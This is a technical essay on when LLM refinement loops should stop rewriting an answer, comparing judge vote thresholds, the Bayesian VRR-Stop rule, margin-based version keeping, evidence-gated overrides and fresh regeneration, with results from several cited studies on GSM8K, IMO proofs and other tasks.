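A high-confidence threshold is a milder form of unanimity, and it did badly in the corrupted-problem test, where the judge had an FPR of 0.364 and an FNR of 0.177. If the judge's votes were independent, requiring seven acceptances out of eight instead of five would cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 12% to 0.5%, but raise the share of right answers rejected from 4% to 43%. The generator damaged 79% of the right answers it rewrote, and the loop finished with 56.2% right answers under the higher threshold, compared with 69.0% under a simple majority.

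Unanimity makes more sense for mathematical proofs, where one missed error can invalidate the whole answer. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop for International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. A model writes a solution and improves it once. The same model, with a different prompt, then lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes this check five times out of five, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

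Five checks would often reject a sound proof, so the pipeline is also designed to reduce the harm from false complaints. An optional step reviews each item in the bug report and deletes any that isn't a real fault. If the generator disagrees with a remaining item, it is encouraged to revise the proof to prevent the misunderstanding. A false negative is then more likely to lead to a clearer explanation than to a different proof.

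The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. In an outside evaluation, the same models reached 21% to 38% accuracy when each chose its best answer from 32 attempts. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the five-pass rule, because the pipeline also used different prompts, more reasoning on each problem and repeated runs. Huang and Yang report that their judge rarely missed critical errors, but they didn't measure its false positive or false negative rate.

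NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 competition, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter acceptance rule. Two models judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The search could run for up to eight rounds. In a separate selection stage, three models each marked every finalist 16 times on a scale from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average. The judges' prompts were tailored to each task, requesting useful criticism during the search and a mark during selection.

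The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The judges' scores during the search implied a total of about 32, and a separate jury of models made the same overestimate. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a blind spot that the models share, which more votes from similar models wouldn't remove.

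The four solved problems account for 28 of those 32 points, so the judges had given the two failed proofs only about 4 points out of 14. Neither proof had passed unanimously. The system submitted them anyway, which makes sense in a contest with no penalty for a wrong proof. In other settings, a program that returns its highest-ranked version after every version has failed should tell the user that they all failed.

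Moshkov and colleagues also mention Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. It extends this kind of loop to research mathematics, with separate agents for generating, verifying and revising.

### Stopping when another rewrite would probably do harm

Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Stop, a rule that uses the votes to estimate the probability b that the current answer is right, then triggers a rewrite only if the rewrite is more likely to help than to harm. Unlike a vote threshold, which doesn't depend on what the generator will do with a rejected answer, VRR-Stop takes this into account.

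Let p be the probability that the answer is right before the judge votes. For a first draft, this is the share of first drafts that are right. If the judge votes M times and accepts S times, Bayes' rule gives

b = p(1 − FNR)^S · FNR^(M−S) / [p(1 − FNR)^S · FNR^(M−S) + (1 − p)FPR^S · (1 − FPR)^(M−S)].

A rewrite changes the probability that the answer is right by (1 − b)α − bβ. This is positive only when b is below α/(α + β), the break-even accuracy from the earlier calculation. The judge's error rates determine how far each vote moves b, but they don't affect the break-even point.

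In an example with the lenient judge, 70% of first drafts are right, the repair rate is 0.3 and the damage rate is 0.2, so the boundary is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the judge accepts an answer in two of three votes, the joint probability of those votes and a right answer is 0.7 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0567. For a wrong answer it is 0.3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.0288. The probability that the answer is right is then b = 0.0567/0.0855 = 0.66, which is above the boundary, so the loop stops. With one acceptance in three, b is 0.13, and the generator rewrites the answer.

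After that rewrite, the probability that the new version is right is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.36, which becomes p for the next round. Two acceptances in three now give a b of only 0.33, so the loop would rewrite again. Three in three give a b of 0.87, so the loop would stop. A majority rule would treat the two rounds alike, although an answer that has already failed once needs stronger evidence.

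The strict judge is a case where the program should sometimes overrule a rejection. The generator in this case has a repair rate of 0.1 and a damage rate of 0.5, so the boundary is 0.17. After one rejection, b is still 0.56, so the loop should keep the answer. b falls below the boundary only after five rejections in a row. Rewriting once at that point would add about 7 right answers per 1,000 questions, whereas rewriting after a single rejection would lose 148. That gain may not be worth the extra judging, so the practical choice with this generator is not to rewrite.

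Rewriting takes time and compute, so a builder can require a minimum gain τ, which lowers the boundary to (α − τ)/(α + β). In the lenient example, requiring a gain of at least 5 percentage points lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5.

VRR-Stop accounts only for the next rewrite. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so a judge that repeats a mistake across votes will move b too far. Estimating the rates takes more labels when the judge is weak or the expected gain is close to zero. In an idealised version of the loop, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(J²Δ²), where Δ is the distance between the expected gain and the minimum gain. Halving J would therefore quadruple the number of labels.

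### How the rules compared on the same problems

Wu and colleagues compared the rules on 500 GSM8K problems in the corrupted-problem setting.

| Rule | Right answers returned | Average number of rewrites in the returned version |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 70.0% | 0 |
| Five fixed rewrites | 11.6% | 5 |
| First version with a majority of votes | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| First version with at least seven votes of eight | 56.2% | 1.92 |
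| Last version with a majority | 50.4% | 2.28 |
| Version with the most votes | 69.6% | 0.73 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than always rewriting five times, but only 2.2 points higher than not rewriting at all, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the generator was working from the wrong problem, almost any rule that rewrote less would have scored well. The test is therefore better evidence that VRR-Stop avoids making answers worse than that it improves them.

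The rule's small lead doesn't seem to come from accurate estimates. When Wu and colleagues ran it with the true error, repair and damage rates, it scored 69.4%, lower than with the estimated rates. The estimates had understated the judge's FPR, so the rule gave more weight to acceptances and stopped sooner. This happened to help in a setting where rewriting a right answer usually made it wrong.

### Keeping the best version by a margin

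When the error rates are unreliable, Wu and colleagues use a rule called VRR-Guard, which doesn't depend on them. The program starts by keeping the first draft. It replaces the kept version with a later one only if the judge gives the later version at least five more votes out of eight, and it returns the version it has kept after the last round.

The margin makes replacement rare. A version with four votes can never lose its place, because a challenger would need nine. VRR-Guard therefore protects right answers from the judge's mistakes, but also wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the lenient judge's votes were independent, a wrong first draft would get at least four of them about 41% of the time. The rule also never stops early, so every question takes five rewrites and 48 judgements.

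| Setting | J | No rewriting | Five fixed rewrites | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Corrupted problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted problem, Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Corrupted problem, Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

VRR-Stop can fail badly when it underestimates the judge's FNR, as the Llama result shows. Its estimate from unlabelled votes was far too low, so it treated rejections as strong evidence of a mistake and rewrote correct answers. With the true rates, the votes would have left b close to 0.80, far above the boundary of 0.05, and the loop would have rewritten nothing.

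VRR-Guard kept nearly all of Llama's right answers. Choosing the version with the most votes, without requiring a margin, scored 45 points lower. In the ordinary loop, where rewrites rarely damaged an answer, the same caution lowered the score by 6.5 points compared with a fixed five rewrites.

The Mistral result suggests that it is too optimistic to assume the judge's votes are independent. Wu and colleagues calculate that Mistral's judge should let a wrong version replace a right one about 5 times in 100,000. Yet VRR-Guard lost 2 percentage points on 300 problems, so it replaced at least six right answers with wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also chose the margin of five using the same seven settings on which they report results, so builders should test it on new data.

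### Comparing versions instead of scoring them

A judge can also compare the old version with the new one, as in Refine-n-Judge, which stops when the judge doesn't prefer the new version. This rule protects a correct answer better than stopping at the first version the judge accepts, because the answer is lost only if a rewrite makes it wrong and the judge then prefers the wrong version.

The judge is least reliable in the comparison that ends the loop. Cayir and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times, with the two versions in random order. The judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original answer, but its consistency fell to 80% within four refinements. When it compared the final version with the one it had rejected, it agreed with its earlier choice only about half the time, so the decision to stop was nearly random.

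When the judge can't tell which of two versions is better, it effectively picks at random. This does little harm if the versions are equally good, but if one is right and the other is wrong, the loop has an even chance of keeping the wrong one. Running each comparison in both orders, and replacing the old version only if the new one wins both times, would make this less likely. Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote.

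They also report that GPT-4 preferred the loop's final answer to the best of ten fresh answers 98.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the loop produced answers a language model prefers, but GPT-4 was not judging correctness. On a task with checkable answers, finding an acronym for a title, the loop was correct 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt.

A judge that usually picks the best version can still lower accuracy. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026), a model draws a box around an object that matches a description, sees the box on the image, and corrects it twice. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. The next table gives results for the better-behaved of two trained models on 505 images.

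| Which box the program returns | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The first | 79.4% |
| The last | 73.9% |
| The first that barely differs from the one before it | 75.6% |
| The one the model is most confident about | 76.2% |
| The best, chosen by someone who knows the answer | 82.0% |

The model's confidence picked out the best box on 84.6% of images, but the first box was already the best on 90% of them, so always keeping the first box would have worked better. Perfect selection would have added only 2.6 points, and the model's wrong choices lost more than that.

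An earlier version of this study reported a gain that came from a flaw in the scoring. For each image, the evaluation kept whichever box was closest to the correct one, which a working system can't do. Anyone testing a loop should score the version that its own stopping rule returns and include the first draft as a baseline.

In some loops, quality rises and then falls, so the aim is to stop near the peak. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for rice growers from an analysis of 28 fields in Japan, then revised it ten times, running new analyses each time. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing which round each came from.

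The scientists' average score rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 in round 3, then fell to 2.64 by round 10. The language models' average rose from 4.78 to 6.21 in round 4 and ended at 5.18. A gate that accepted any version with a model average of 5 or more would have rejected the first version and accepted the last, which the scientists thought was worse. Later versions were less concise and included more economic advice, although the data contained nothing about costs.

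The models were better at ranking the versions than at scoring them. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the round each model scored highest with the round the scientists scored highest, on seven criteria and their average. The best judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, was within one round of the scientists on seven of these eight comparisons (87.5%). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, was that close on only one (12.5%), and it had written the advice.

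This is weaker support for judge-based stopping than it first appears. The scientists' favourites clustered so closely that always choosing round 3 would also have come within one round of the favourite on seven of the eight series. The study covers a single sequence of revisions, and the researchers identified the best of the 14 judges only after seeing the results.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' advice is still reasonable. They suggest testing candidate judges against expert scores on a pilot run and excluding any judge from the generator's model family. In later runs, the loop would end once the highest score so far stops rising, and an expert would check only the chosen version.

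### Limiting what the judge may overrule

The same judge can do more or less harm depending on what its verdict can change. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested this by applying different decision rules to the same sets of four answers, with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. They studied the choice between finished answers, not a refinement loop, but a loop makes the same choice when it selects which version to keep.

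For questions with source documents, the rule defaults to the most common answer. The judge's preferred answer can replace it only if the preferred answer appears word for word in the documents and the most common answer doesn't. If neither appears, the program can return a newly derived answer that does. For arithmetic questions, the program returns a newly derived and checked answer if it can parse one, and the most common answer otherwise.

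| Rule | GSM8K (500 questions) | HotpotQA (300 questions) | HotpotQA confirmation set (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Evidence rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the larger sets, giving the judge full control scored barely higher than taking the most common answer. On the confirmation set, it did worse than taking the first answer. The evidence rule scored highest each time, although its lead over the judge was not statistically significant in any of the three tests.

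Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the decision rule, but the evidence rule could also return answers that weren't among the original four. On GSM8K it didn't use the judge's preferred answer, so that gain came from solving the problem again and checking the result. On the confirmation set, the rule never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one, but only six majority answers were correct, so this is limited reassurance.

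A refinement loop could treat the current version as the default and require evidence before replacing it. For a factual answer, the evidence might be a passage that supports the new version and contradicts the old one. For code, it might be a test that the old version fails and the new one passes. This rule makes one kind of false positive more common, because it keeps a wrong answer when nobody can produce evidence against it. A word-for-word check of the evidence would also reject valid paraphrases.

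### Starting again, withholding the answer or asking a person

After a rejection, rewriting the answer is better if the critique gives the generator new information, such as which test failed. Starting afresh is better if the old answer keeps leading the generator to the same mistake, or if rewriting often damages correct answers. When Wu and colleagues corrupted the problem partway through a run, repeated rewriting ended at 12% accuracy, while fresh answers with the same budget stayed between 47% and 85%. The corruption was in the rewriting prompt, which biases the comparison towards fresh answers, but real rewriting prompts can also lose or distort part of the task.

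In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) check an answer once and, if it fails, have the model answer again from scratch. In a test where an answer key identified the failures, GPT-3.5 averaged 76.9% across nine benchmarks with this method and 70.7% after three rounds of Reflexion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 75.9% and 73.3%.

The gains may not come entirely from starting afresh, because the new attempts also drew on a collection of similar mistakes that a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, had corrected in advance. The answer key also made no false rejections, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a judge that makes them.

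More rounds can also take much longer for a small gain. DTScribe, a system that turns documents about digital twins (computer models of physical systems) into structured descriptions, uses a judge to refine the details it extracts. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) found that this refinement loop raised the average running time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds and improved extraction accuracy by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 85% to about 87%. The times are useful only for comparison, because the researchers ran many experiments at once on a hosted server.

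A second loop in the same system used a program to check whether the finished description was valid. With up to four retries, this loop raised the success rate of gpt-oss-20b by 39.6 points on average. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gained only 4.4 points because it could rarely fix the errors. The same program defined success, so it couldn't produce a false positive by that measure, but a valid description could still contain false information. Even so, Fiter and colleagues recommend the validity check for medium-sized models and the judge only when time and budget allow.

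Stopping can be the right choice even when the answer isn't reliable enough to trust. In the example with the lenient judge, two acceptances out of three verdicts gave a b of 0.66. Another rewrite would have been more likely to hurt than help, but the answer still had about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

Whether the program should return the answer depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c, and withholding the answer is worth 0. Returning the answer is better than withholding it only if b, the probability that it is right, is above c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.8. The program should then withhold an answer if b is 0.66, but it can return one that won all three votes, for which b is 0.96.

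If a person can always supply the right answer, but asking carries a penalty of h, the program should ask rather than return its own answer when (1 − b)(1 + c) is greater than h. With c = 4 and h = 0.5, it should ask whenever b is below 0.9. A program that can't estimate b can still send a case to a person when the votes are split or when it runs out of rounds without the judge accepting an answer.

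### Which rule to use

The table assumes the builder has measured J, α and β on labelled answers. J is "near zero" when its confidence interval includes zero.

| Measured rates | When to rewrite | What to return |
|---|---|---|
| J near zero, and the share of right first drafts is above α/(α + β) | Never | The first draft, or a person's answer if mistakes are costly |
| J near zero, and the share of right first drafts is below α/(α + β) | For a fixed number of rounds, chosen from labelled results | The last version |
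| J clearly positive, α well above β | When b is below α/(α + β), which will be most cases of doubt | The version on which the loop stops, after several acceptances if mistakes are costly |
| J clearly positive, α and β similar | Only when b is below α/(α + β) | The current version if b is high enough for the use, otherwise a person's answer |
| J clearly positive, α near zero or well below β | Rarely or never | The first draft if b is high enough, otherwise a fresh attempt or a person's answer |
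| Rates unknown, or out of date after a change of model or task | Up to a low round limit | The first draft, unless a later version wins by a wide margin |
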